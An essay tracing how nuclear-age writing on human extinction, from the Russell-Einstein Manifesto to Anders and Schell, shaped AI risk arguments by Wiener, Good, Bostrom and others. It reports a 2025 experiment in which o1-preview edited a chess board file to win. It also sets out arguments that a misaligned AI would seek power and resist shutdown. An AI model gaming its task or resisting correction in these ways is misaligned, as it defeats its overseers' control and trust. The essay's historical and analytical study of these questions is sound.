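# From the Bomb to AI: How Nuclear-Age Thought About Human Extinction Shaped Arguments About AI Risk

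## What did the nuclear age make thinkers say about human extinction?

Human extinction is the death of the whole human species, with no successors. Before 1945, people who wrote about it mostly pictured a plague, a dying sun or the judgement of God. After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, philosophers and scientists began to argue that humans could cause their own extinction, and they spent the next four decades working out what that meant for people alive at the time. Most of their writing concerns nuclear weapons and the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Many of their questions have returned in the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end or permanently cripple humanity.

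### From Hiroshima to the hydrogen bomb

The French writer and philosopher Albert Camus responded within two days of Hiroshima, in an unsigned editorial for the newspaper *Combat*. He found it indecent that the French, British and American press were celebrating such a discovery. Camus (1945) wrote in *Peace, the only combat* that humanity would soon have to choose between "collective suicide and the intelligent use of scientific conquests".

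Jean-Paul Sartre, the leading French existentialist, dated his own essay 20 August 1945. He was responding to the joyless end of the war in a hungry Paris, where, as he wrote in *The Aftermath of War*, "the War has ended but Peace has not begun". The passage on the bomb, which Bousquet (2024) quotes at length in *Nuclear existentialism*, goes further than Camus had. Sartre thought that a community that holds the bomb is responsible for its own life and death, and will have to consent every day and every minute to living.

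The bombs of 1945 drew their energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, also fuses light ones, which according to Bousquet increased explosive power a thousandfold. The United States tested its first such device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953. That year the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to two minutes to midnight (Beard and Bronson, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, 2023). In 1954, an American test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific scattered radioactive dust over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Most people had thought of nuclear war as the loss of cities, but after Bikini they also had to consider the fallout that might reach everyone else.

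The philosopher Bertrand Russell took up that worry in a BBC broadcast on 23 December 1954, heard by more than six million people. He then turned the talk into a statement for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to sign. Albert Einstein agreed to sign it in a letter of 11 April 1955, one of the last acts of his public life, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. Russell released the statement in London on 9 July with eleven signatories, nine of whom already held Nobel prizes.

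*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) calls the destruction of London, New York and Moscow one of the "minor disasters" of a nuclear war, since the world might recover from it in a few centuries. The signatories were more worried about fallout. Engineers could now build a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. If it exploded near the ground or under water, it would send radioactive particles into the upper air, and these would sink back slowly over a very wide area. The signatories feared that enough bombs would kill everybody, a minority immediately and the majority slowly from disease.

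The manifesto presented human extinction as possible, not certain. Its central sentence reports that the best authorities are unanimous, but they agree only that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". (That is the wording on the site of Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that grew out of the manifesto; Beard and Bronson quote a version with the weaker "might possibly".) The signatories add that no one knows how far the radioactive particles would spread, and that no expert will call the worst results certain. Russell had also softened his own ending. He had told radio listeners that if they could not forget their quarrels, nothing lay before them but universal death; the manifesto warned of "the risk of universal death".

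The signatories gave no calculation. They relied on expert opinion, and reported that the people who knew most were the gloomiest. They also dropped their hedge when they made their demand, writing that humanity would either renounce war or put an end to itself. That choice leaves out a war that killed hundreds of millions but left survivors, which their own caveats allow for.

### The philosophers of the bomb

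The German philosopher Günther Anders was responding to both the hydrogen bomb and the Nazi extermination camps. His essay *Reflections on the H Bomb*, published in the American magazine *Dissent* in 1956, divided history into three chapters. In the first, all men are mortal; in the second, which began with the camps, all men are exterminable; in the third, "Mankind as a whole is exterminable". He thought that people's ability to act had outgrown their ability to imagine, feel and take responsibility for what they do, and he called this the Promethean gap.

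The philosopher Karl Jaspers spoke about the bomb on German radio in 1956 and published a long book on it in 1958, translated as *The Future of Mankind*. As Andrén (2019) points out in *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*, he judged humanity's annihilation to be likely, not merely possible. But he considered totalitarianism an equal danger and refused to submit to it for the sake of survival.

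Hans Morgenthau, a German-born American scholar of international politics, supported building the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but later changed his mind. Bousquet thinks reading Jaspers probably had much to do with the change. Morgenthau's short essay "Death in the Nuclear Age" (1961) is about how mass death would affect the meaning of each individual death. He gave the example of Hector, whom Priam mourns. If Hector and everyone who could remember him died at the same moment, Morgenthau wrote, both his life and his death would lose their meaning. Michael Krepon reprints the key passages in Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018).

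When the philosopher Hans Jonas published his main work on ethics, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in German in 1979, he was responding to ecological damage and genetic engineering as well as nuclear war. His rule, as quoted in a review in the Claremont Review of Books, is that no one may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole on an action. He paired it with a "heuristics of fear," under which the bad forecast should count for more than the good one when everything is at stake.

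The American journalist Jonathan Schell wrote *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) during the renewed arms race. In it, he distinguished two losses that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. The first is the death of everyone now living. The second is the cancellation of all future generations, which he called a "second death" and thought was in a sense even larger.

### A new power, and the choice it brings

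These writers disagree about a great deal, but they share an argument. Earlier catastrophes destroyed people, cities and empires, but humanity always survived without anyone having to decide that it should. Once people have the means to end the species, it survives only as long as they refrain from using them, so survival becomes something humanity has to keep doing. Camus wrote of a choice, Sartre of consent, and Jaspers of a freedom that each person has to exercise.

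People had thought about human extinction before the bomb. Beard and Bronson trace the idea to the discovery of fossils, which showed that whole species had vanished, and to the spread of atheism, which removed the expectation of an afterlife. Mary Shelley imagined the last man alive in an 1826 novel, and H. G. Wells wrote about atomic weapons before any existed. Anders knew that some people had considered the end of the world earlier, and mentioned philosophers who toyed with cosmic catastrophe and Christians who expected the end at any moment. But he claimed that no earlier generation had the power to wipe out humanity.

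The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work shaped much of the later writing on AI, also treats the danger as new, but for a different reason. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) writes that, apart from the rare comet or asteroid, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. He dates the first man-made one to the first atomic test, because some of the scientists involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics has since shown that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it because he judges a risk by what people can rule out when they make the decision. His account therefore differs from that of Anders, who dated the new age from a real capacity to destroy.

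Bousquet points out that Camus and Sartre saw the suicide of the species in the news from Japan, although no state in 1945 had an arsenal remotely able to cause it. He thinks the prospect became conceivable only with the hydrogen bomb and the rough balance that the two superpowers' arsenals reached in the mid-1960s, which would make even the manifesto early. Camus's editorial is vaguer than Bousquet's reading of it, because "collective suicide" leaves open whether anyone would survive. Camus writes of "the agony of the species" later, in an essay of 1948.

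Bousquet defends the two men by arguing that they cared about the bomb in the abstract, as the sign that humanity had crossed a threshold, and that they correctly foresaw what would follow. This seems fair, but their argument looks equally good in 1945, with a handful of bombs, and in 1965, with many thousands, so it cannot be used to judge how great the danger is in a given year. Judging that requires physical evidence about what the weapons would do.

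Asking humanity to choose to continue raises a further difficulty, because humanity has no single will. Of all these writers, Anders saw the consequences most clearly. He argued that so many people and machines each perform some small step towards the explosion that in the end no one is its author. Everyone involved can have a good conscience because no step required anyone to use it. If Anders is right, there is no one who can make the choice. Jaspers replied, in effect, that each individual must make it, and that a few people who changed would lead the rest to change. Bousquet objects that the existentialists never specified how changes in individuals would change politics, and an answer is hard to find in their texts.

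### Existentialists and nuclear realists

Scholars have since sorted these writers under two overlapping labels. One is "nuclear existentialism", which Bousquet applies to Camus, Sartre, Jaspers, Morgenthau and Anders. Existentialism was the mid-century movement that asked how people can give their lives meaning in a universe that has none, and it made awareness of one's own death central. In Bousquet's account, the five share an interest in what the bomb does to the meaning of life and death, and a belief that the solution begins with a change inside each person.

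Van Munster and Sylvest (2014), in *Reclaiming nuclear politics?*, group Russell with Anders, the American critic of technology Lewis Mumford and the German-born political scientist John Herz. They call the four "nuclear realists" and date their thought to about 1952 to 1963. The nuclear realists' central belief was that modern liberal society could escape collective suicide only by rethinking its foundations. They spent much of their effort on institutions and policy, above all on deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Herz listed ways deterrence could fail, including lunatics, misread intentions and trigger-happy officials. Russell compared it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race at each other and the first to swerve loses.

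Neither group was a school of thought. Van Munster and Sylvest say that "nuclear realism" is their own construction and that none of the four used the name. Anders is counted in both groups, although he was scathing about existentialism, which he thought was as nihilistic as the bomb. Although Morgenthau is among the most famous realists in the study of international politics, he is not one of the four. Van Munster and Sylvest mention him only as someone who later reached some of the same conclusions.

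The division matters most on the subject of fear. Jaspers and Anders wanted people to be more afraid of the bomb because they expected fear to wake them up. Anders was again an exception among the nuclear realists, most of whom opposed a politics of fear, according to Bousquet. Russell held that fear degrades people and leads them away from reason.

### The argument about AI in outline

Bostrom's 2002 paper supplied the term that most later writers use, "existential risk". It defines this as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The definition is wider than extinction because it includes outcomes in which humanity survives with its potential permanently diminished. Bostrom argues that nuclear war qualifies because nobody can be sure it would not exterminate humankind, which is much the same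 reasoning that the signatories of 1955 gave.

A few paragraphs later he gives an early, very short version of the AI risk argument. The makers of the first superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity. His example is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. The present, fuller argument runs roughly as follows.

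1. People are trying to build AI systems more capable than themselves at nearly every intellectual task, and may succeed.
2. Such systems will pursue goals over long stretches of time, without a person directing each step.
3. Developers have no reliable way to make those goals match what they intend. A mismatch of this kind is called misalignment.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a misaligned system would have reason to gain power and to avoid correction or shutdown.
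5. A system far more capable than people could succeed in this, and so end humanity or permanently take control of its future away from it.

A sceptic can reject any of these steps. Some doubt that such systems are near. Others doubt that a capable system must have goals of its own, or that a mismatch would be large enough to matter before somebody noticed and fixed it. The fourth step alone has no counterpart in the nuclear writings. A hydrogen bomb has no reason to resist its owners, and every route to catastrophe that Russell or Anders described depends on people who build, guard and fire the weapons. In the AI argument, people could cause their own extinction without anyone deciding to attack.

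## Who first applied the warnings about the bomb to thinking machines?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener most directly connected the danger of the bomb to thinking machines. In a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, he warned that governments might let a learning machine decide when to start a nuclear war, and that the machine might win by the rules it was following in a way that destroyed the country. A few people had worried about intelligent machines before him, but they had not connected that worry to the bomb.

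One was the computing pioneer Alan Turing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme in Manchester, Turing (1951) pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his novel *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark Turing made in 1951, that even if people kept the machines subservient by switching them off at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

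### Wiener's war game

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and refused military work after the Second World War. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* traces cybernetics, the science Wiener founded, to his wartime research on anti-aircraft guns. Cybernetics studies feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and adjusts. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes a draft warning about automation that Wiener wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the editor turned down. In it, he predicted that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else.

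*Science* printed the Chicago lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) questioned the common reassurance that machines produce only what people put into them, so people can always step in and change their course. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but worried that they might do so long after it had finished its task, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can see the danger and react.

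Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. Such a program scores each possible move and plays the one with the highest score. In the simplest case the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x measures something like pieces gained or freedom to move, and each w is the weight given to that factor. A basic program keeps its weights fixed, but a learning program periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would have fitted the games that were won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs could beat the people who had written them. They were still clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because they used one strategy for the whole game. But the programmers no longer had completely effective control, because they could not foresee the play even though they had chosen the factors.

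Wiener then applied this to war. A learning machine needs a record to learn from, and no record of nuclear wars exists. Fighting enough of them to create one would probably wipe out humanity first. So programmers would have to train the machine on war games, and somebody would have to define what counts as winning. If that definition differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might well find a policy that would "win a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival.

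To stop a machine in time, people need information as well as an off switch. Wiener compared people who lack this information to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no signal of their body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener feared the combination of a badly stated purpose and a machine too fast to correct. People can limit the harm from a badly stated purpose if they can see the results and correct it, and a machine's speed does no harm if its purpose is right. He concluded that anyone using a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

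Wiener developed the point in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) through W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", which he had also used in the lecture. A couple use a wish-granting talisman to ask for £200. They soon receive exactly that sum from their son's employer, as compensation for his death in a factory accident. Wiener wrote that magic in such tales is literal-minded, and he expected automation to be the same. A war-gaming machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had included survival in the definition of victory.

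Wiener thought a programmer could forget to account for survival because nobody was an expert in atomic war. Nobody had been through one in which both sides used the weapons. Estimates of the damage were therefore guesses, and people who guessed low could pass for patriots. Generals and missile companies also had reasons to prefer a war that the nation could survive. Wiener thought the same ignorance limited "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, because an engineer can build one only against a danger he already understands.

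The checkers results had been observed, but Wiener was guessing that a machine might be put in charge of the nuclear button. In 1964 he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia and the United States were toying with the idea. That year, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said he would be very surprised if nobody were considering it. He wanted instead a system that would show people the consequences of pushing the button under many different circumstances and tell them when not to push it.

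### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of the learning checkers programs, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. "A machine is not a genie", Samuel wrote; it does not work by magic and has no will. The intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

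This is a fair description of the programs of 1960, but it misses most of Wiener's argument. The bottle factory has no will, yet it ruins its owner by doing what he asked. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions even helps explain how this can happen. If a programmer asks for victory and the machine works out the steps, those steps come from his request, but he may never have thought of them and might be horrified if he had.

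Wiener and Samuel agreed on this more than their exchange suggests. In 1981 an editor asked Samuel to comment on a paper that Wiener had written around 1952. Samuel (1981) picked out a sentence in which Wiener denied that machines threaten humanity through "an independent will" and called machines a material embodiment of people's own stupidities and shortcomings. Samuel thought this conclusion was still valid, but he described Wiener's later warnings as "an almost paranoid obsession" and judged that they had proved largely unjustified. The years since those warnings provide little evidence about the one on nuclear war, however. Wiener was warning about what would happen if a government let a learning machine make the decision, and no government is known to have done so.

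Samuel's objection does have force against another passage of the 1960 article, in which Wiener compared machines to slaves. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Many clever Greek slaves, he thought, must have dominated their duller Roman masters. But slaves resist because they have wishes of their own, and Wiener gave no reason why a machine should have any. He therefore did not explain how a machine that misreads its orders would become one that dominates people.

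### The argument in its modern form

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a reason why a machine might resist being switched off. He quotes Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine and calls the difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. He then considers a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so the errand alone gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if it has no will to live. Wiener expected people to fail because they would notice the danger too late. In Russell's version, they may notice in time but find that the switch no longer works.

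Wiener told designers to make sure they had put the right purpose into the machine. Russell doubts that anyone can write down human purposes completely, so he proposes building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine would let a person turn it off, because the attempt is evidence that it is doing something unwanted. The proposal depends on the machine staying uncertain and interpreting that evidence correctly. A machine that had confidently learned the wrong purpose would have the same problem as the one in Wiener's war game.

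*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* describes a 2025 experiment close to the games Wiener had in mind. Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models access to a computer and told them to win at chess against Stockfish, a far stronger chess program. Some of the models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay Stockfish. In one case, o1-preview changed the file that stored the positions of the pieces to give itself a winning board. Its written reasoning had included the point that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly.

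The set-up encouraged this, because honest play was almost hopeless, the model had access to the file, and nothing was at stake. The result is still relevant to Wiener's picture of a literal-minded machine. He assumed that a game-playing machine would win by the rules, and that harm would come from what its makers had failed to tell it. The model seems to have been able to distinguish winning from winning fairly, so ignorance does not explain what it did. A machine therefore has to act on what people mean as well as understand it.

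### Good's last invention

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, wrote about machines and human extinction in June 1959, six months before Wiener's lecture. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. He did not bring up nuclear war there.

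In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) dismissed the view, which Samuel defended, that a computer does only what its program tells it. He called it a cliché that was becoming less convincing now that computers played checkers and proved theorems. Some people thought a machine that felt no pleasure or pain could have no motives. Good replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives.

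Good made his best-known statement of the argument three years later, and Barrat reprints the main passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

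The definition almost directly implies that such a machine could design a better one, but not that the process would be fast or go far, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good had considered a similar possibility in 1962, when he admitted that machine intelligence might have a limit but thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a footnote he allowed that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise. He based his optimism on a comparison with animals. If engineers could match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he thought, they could match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for only a little more. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

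Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes that people who quote the passage often cut this condition. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine to solve the problem that the machine creates. A machine that was not docile would have no reason to give honest instructions, and people would struggle to check advice from something so much cleverer than they are. Its makers would therefore have to make it docile before they could trust its advice about control. Good identified this task in his earlier remark about giving machines the aim of serving people, but he did not explain how to do it.

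*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Barrat takes Good to mean that problems such as the nuclear arms race had become too hard for humans to solve. Good's 1962 essay supports that reading. In it he suggested that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference and would presumably decide to join together, which he called "a possible route to world government". The Russell-Einstein Manifesto had asked governments to give up war, whereas Good, perhaps half joking, hoped that their machines would settle the matter for them, though he gave no reason why two machines built by enemies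 should agree.

Good's claim also gave people a reason to hurry. Wiener had ended his article by rejecting the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. Good thought delay was more dangerous, but he changed his mind in old age. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography to accompany an award. Barrat, who obtained a copy from Good's former assistant, quotes him as suspecting that "survival" in that opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". Good now thought that international competition, which had been part of the case for building the machine, made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

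### Anders and the shame of being outdone

Günther Anders was more interested in how machines affect the people who admire them. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) he described "Promethean shame", the feeling of inferiority people have before things they have made. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* explains that people come to revere the strength, speed and precision of their products, and start to measure themselves by the same standards. They then feel ashamed that they were born and not manufactured, since nobody can redesign them the way engineers redesign machines. In a passage quoted by Desperado Philosophy, Anders pictures a man shaking his head at what a machine can do, while it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". Turing had predicted that people would feel humbled once machines could outthink them, but Anders thought the machines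 of the 1950s already made people feel this way.

Anders believed that this feeling made people willing to hand over decisions, and his example came from the Korean War. As Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* retells it, General Douglas MacArthur lost control of strategy to an "electronic brain" that was supposed to calculate with all the data, which Anders stressed meant all the data one could feed to a computer. The story is historically doubtful. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general had publicly challenged his policy, which is enough to explain his fall. Anders also exaggerated on purpose, as Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet* points out, because he thought people would not otherwise see what he was describing. His point about the data holds without the anecdote, and it resembles Wiener's point about victory.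 Both men saw that somebody has to put a war into a form that a machine can handle, and that what matters most may be lost in doing so.

They also agreed that people can use a machine as an excuse. Anders wrote of computers that "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while the humans beside them wash their hands in innocence. Wiener described "gadget worshipers" who want to pass a terrible decision to something that looks objective. He compared them to a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier need believe he fired a fatal shot. He also compared them to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi camps and whose defence likewise shifted the responsibility elsewhere. He predicted that the official who pushes the button in the last atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way. In the same year, 1964, Anders published an open letter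 to Eichmann's son, arguing that the conditions that had produced Eichmann were still in place.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz applied these ideas to present-day AI in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019). She finds that people describe AI as either an incredible miracle or an incredible horror, and in both cases as a technology nobody can master. She wants to return attention to the responsibilities of those who produce it, and argues that people must exercise their moral imagination or lose the capacity for moral responsibility.

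Her criticism applies to some of the writing about AI risk, including Good's late remark that people are lemmings. It does not apply to the argument that Wiener began and Stuart Russell extended, because whether a machine would pursue a badly stated goal with disastrous results does not depend on how people feel about machines. Promethean shame might explain why a government would give a computer the decision. But Anders supported the idea with observation and anecdote, and many people use calculators without feeling ashamed of their own arithmetic.

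## By what routes did nuclear-age ideas reach today's writers on AI risk?

Wiener and Good worried about both the bomb and thinking machines, but that does not show that today's writers on AI risk learned the worry from them. The strongest evidence that an idea passed from one writer to another is a citation or acknowledgement, because it records whom the later writer read or talked to. A shared person or institution is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the idea could have passed between them. Resemblance alone is the weakest, because people who think about the same problem often reach the same idea independently.

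Similar ideas can easily give a false impression of influence. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, warns that humanity's power is outgrowing its wisdom and that the risk rises as the gap widens. This resembles Anders's Promethean gap, but Ord, an Oxford philosopher, could have written it without having heard of Anders. He had a more immediate source in the astronomer Carl Sagan. Ord's first chapter opens with a passage by Sagan about civilisations that acquire immense powers through science and survive only if they are lucky or prudent.

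Citations and people involved in both connect Cold War thought to the AI risk literature by three routes. One runs through the philosopher John Leslie, another through organisations that atomic scientists founded, and the third through transhumanists, who think people should use technology to exceed their biological limits.

### John Leslie and the doomsday argument

Leslie published *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* in 1996. Bostrom drew on it in his 2002 paper, where he called it excellent, referred readers to it for the ethics of extinction, took from it a figure for the world's plutonium stock, and thanked Leslie for comments. In their essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Cirkovic thanked Leslie "for stimulating our interest in extreme risk many years ago".

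Leslie was also the main champion of the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had first proposed. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose, for simplicity, that humanity will either die out fairly soon, after 200 billion births, or last for a very long time and reach 200 trillion. If a person living now is in effect a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of drawing their exact place in the order of births is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second. That place is therefore 1,000 times likelier if humanity dies out soon. Someone who initially gave early extinction a 1% chance should then raise it to about 91%, because the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99. The weak point is the random draw, because it is unclear why anyone should reason that way or which group the draw is from. Bostrom thinks the argument may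 be sound in theory but that some of the conditions for applying it do not hold in humanity's actual case.

The doomsday argument grew out of cosmologists' reasoning about what observers should expect to see, and following it requires no knowledge of nuclear weapons. Leslie did take it to a nuclear audience in "Risking the World's End," a 1989 article in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* that Bostrom also cites. Leslie therefore passed on some facts and worries from the nuclear age together with an argument from cosmology.

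### What Bostrom cited, and what he left out

Bostrom's paper lists 104 works, a handful of them from the nuclear age. He cites Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis for President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war was "somewhere between one out of three and even". He takes a remark attributed to John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, from an essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Von Neumann reportedly said he was absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Bostrom also mentions the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as works that can help people imagine extinction.

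Bostrom's reasoning relies more on *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling, than on any other nuclear source. Schelling described the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state that would never start a nuclear war on purpose can still frighten its rival by letting a crisis slip partly out of anyone's control. Bostrom applies this idea to nanotechnology, the proposed technology for building machines out of individual molecules. He argues that engineers could make such machines very safe, but governments may prefer them risky, as they did when they kept nuclear missiles on hair-trigger alert. He also cites the physicist Mark Gubrud for the claim that nanotechnology would give rivals even stronger reasons than nuclear weapons did to build up arsenals and strike first.

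The nuclear thinkers in Bostrom's paper are statesmen and strategists. It leaves out Camus, Sartre, Jaspers, Anders, Jonas, Bertrand Russell and Schell, though some of its reasoning is close to theirs. In *The fate of the Earth*, Schell argued that once people learn extinction is possible, they must act as though it were certain. Bostrom likewise counts nuclear war because nobody can rule extinction out. He may have found the idea in Leslie's book or worked it out himself. He also used it for a different purpose, to decide which risks to list, whereas Schell was telling people what they may not do.

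Bostrom complains that scholars have published more on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks, yet he acknowledges a "vast literature" on the strategy and politics of preventing nuclear war, to which he has nothing to add. He evidently thought of it as belonging to another subject. A later passage of *The Precipice* suggests how this could happen. Because one risk dominated the twentieth century, philosophers wrote about it under the name of "nuclear ethics", and the conversation faded when the Cold War ended. Around 2001, there were very few books on human extinction in general. I think this explains much of the gap, but Schell's book was famous and was about extinction.

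The table below shows which of eight writers appear in the reference lists of the main works. The writers are Bertrand Russell, Wiener, Good, Schell, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, Jaspers, Anders and Jonas. The works are Bostrom's 2002 paper and his *Superintelligence* (2014), Ord's book, Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and did as much as anyone to start the present debate.

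| Work | Named | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2002) | None | All eight |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Good | Russell, Wiener, Schell, Parfit, Jaspers, Anders, Jonas |
| Bostrom (2014), Ord (2020), Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Not checked | Not checked |

The Russell in Yudkowsky's reference list is Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, not Bertrand Russell. The only work on the bomb in the list is Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Reference lists undercount influence because people also pick up ideas from conversation, films and other people's summaries. But neither of the two lists checked, both from founding documents of the field, includes the philosophers of the bomb.

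### The scientists' organisations

The route through the scientists is much easier to trace. During the war, some physicists working on the American bomb project in Chicago began to organise over how to keep nuclear technology safe. According to Beard and Bronson, they helped advance the Franck report of June 1945, which predicted a dangerous arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. Four months after Hiroshima, they published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, married to one of the project's scientists, drew the Doomsday Clock for its cover in 1947, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. It was only a design until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and the editor moved the hands to three minutes.

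The *Bulletin* later widened its subject beyond nuclear weapons. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis (Hecker, 2018), quotes its description of the Clock as an indicator of the world's vulnerability to nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) report that by 2020 the Clock stood at 100 seconds to midnight, closer than at any point in the Cold War. The setting is an editorial judgement, so it reflects how worried the *Bulletin*'s experts are and does not measure the danger itself.

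The Russell-Einstein Manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, started in 1957. The conferences let scientists from the two blocs talk when their governments barely could. Beard and Bronson credit them with vital background work for the test-ban treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Russell had expected the danger to extend beyond nuclear weapons. An essay in The New York Review of Books mentions a letter in which he told Einstein that biological warfare would eventually pose the same threat.

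Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, carried this tradition into the present field. His 2003 book, *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in America, gave present civilisation a 50–50 chance of surviving the century, according to a review of Ord in Undark (2020). Civilisation could collapse without the species dying out. Rees's foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* begins with H. G. Wells and the founding of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, then argues that biology, computing and other new technologies could bring threats as grave as the bomb. He calls the Doomsday Clock "not such a good metaphor" for these newer dangers because they may not arrive as a sudden worldwide catastrophe.

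Rees also writes there that a superintelligent machine could be "the last invention that humans need ever make". This repeats Good's 1965 sentence almost word for word, but doesn't name Good and omits his condition that the machine be docile. Such close wording is much better evidence of influence than a general similarity of ideas, and the phrase certainly started with Good. However, Rees could have picked it up without reading Good, since by 2008 it had been in circulation for decades.

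In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the founding engineers of Skype. Tallinn had become interested in the subject by reading Yudkowsky. The centre brought together the scientists' tradition and one that had developed separately, mostly in California.

### The transhumanists

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, did much to shape that other tradition. In *Engines of Creation*, published in the mid-1980s, he described molecular machines that could copy themselves. He thought they might transform medicine and industry, but warned that they might also destroy life on Earth. He co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for them. Bostrom presented an early version of his paper at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. He cites Drexler's books and several Foresight papers, and thanks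 Bill Joy, among others, for discussions. Joy, a computer scientist, had recently published a much-discussed warning about the same technologies.

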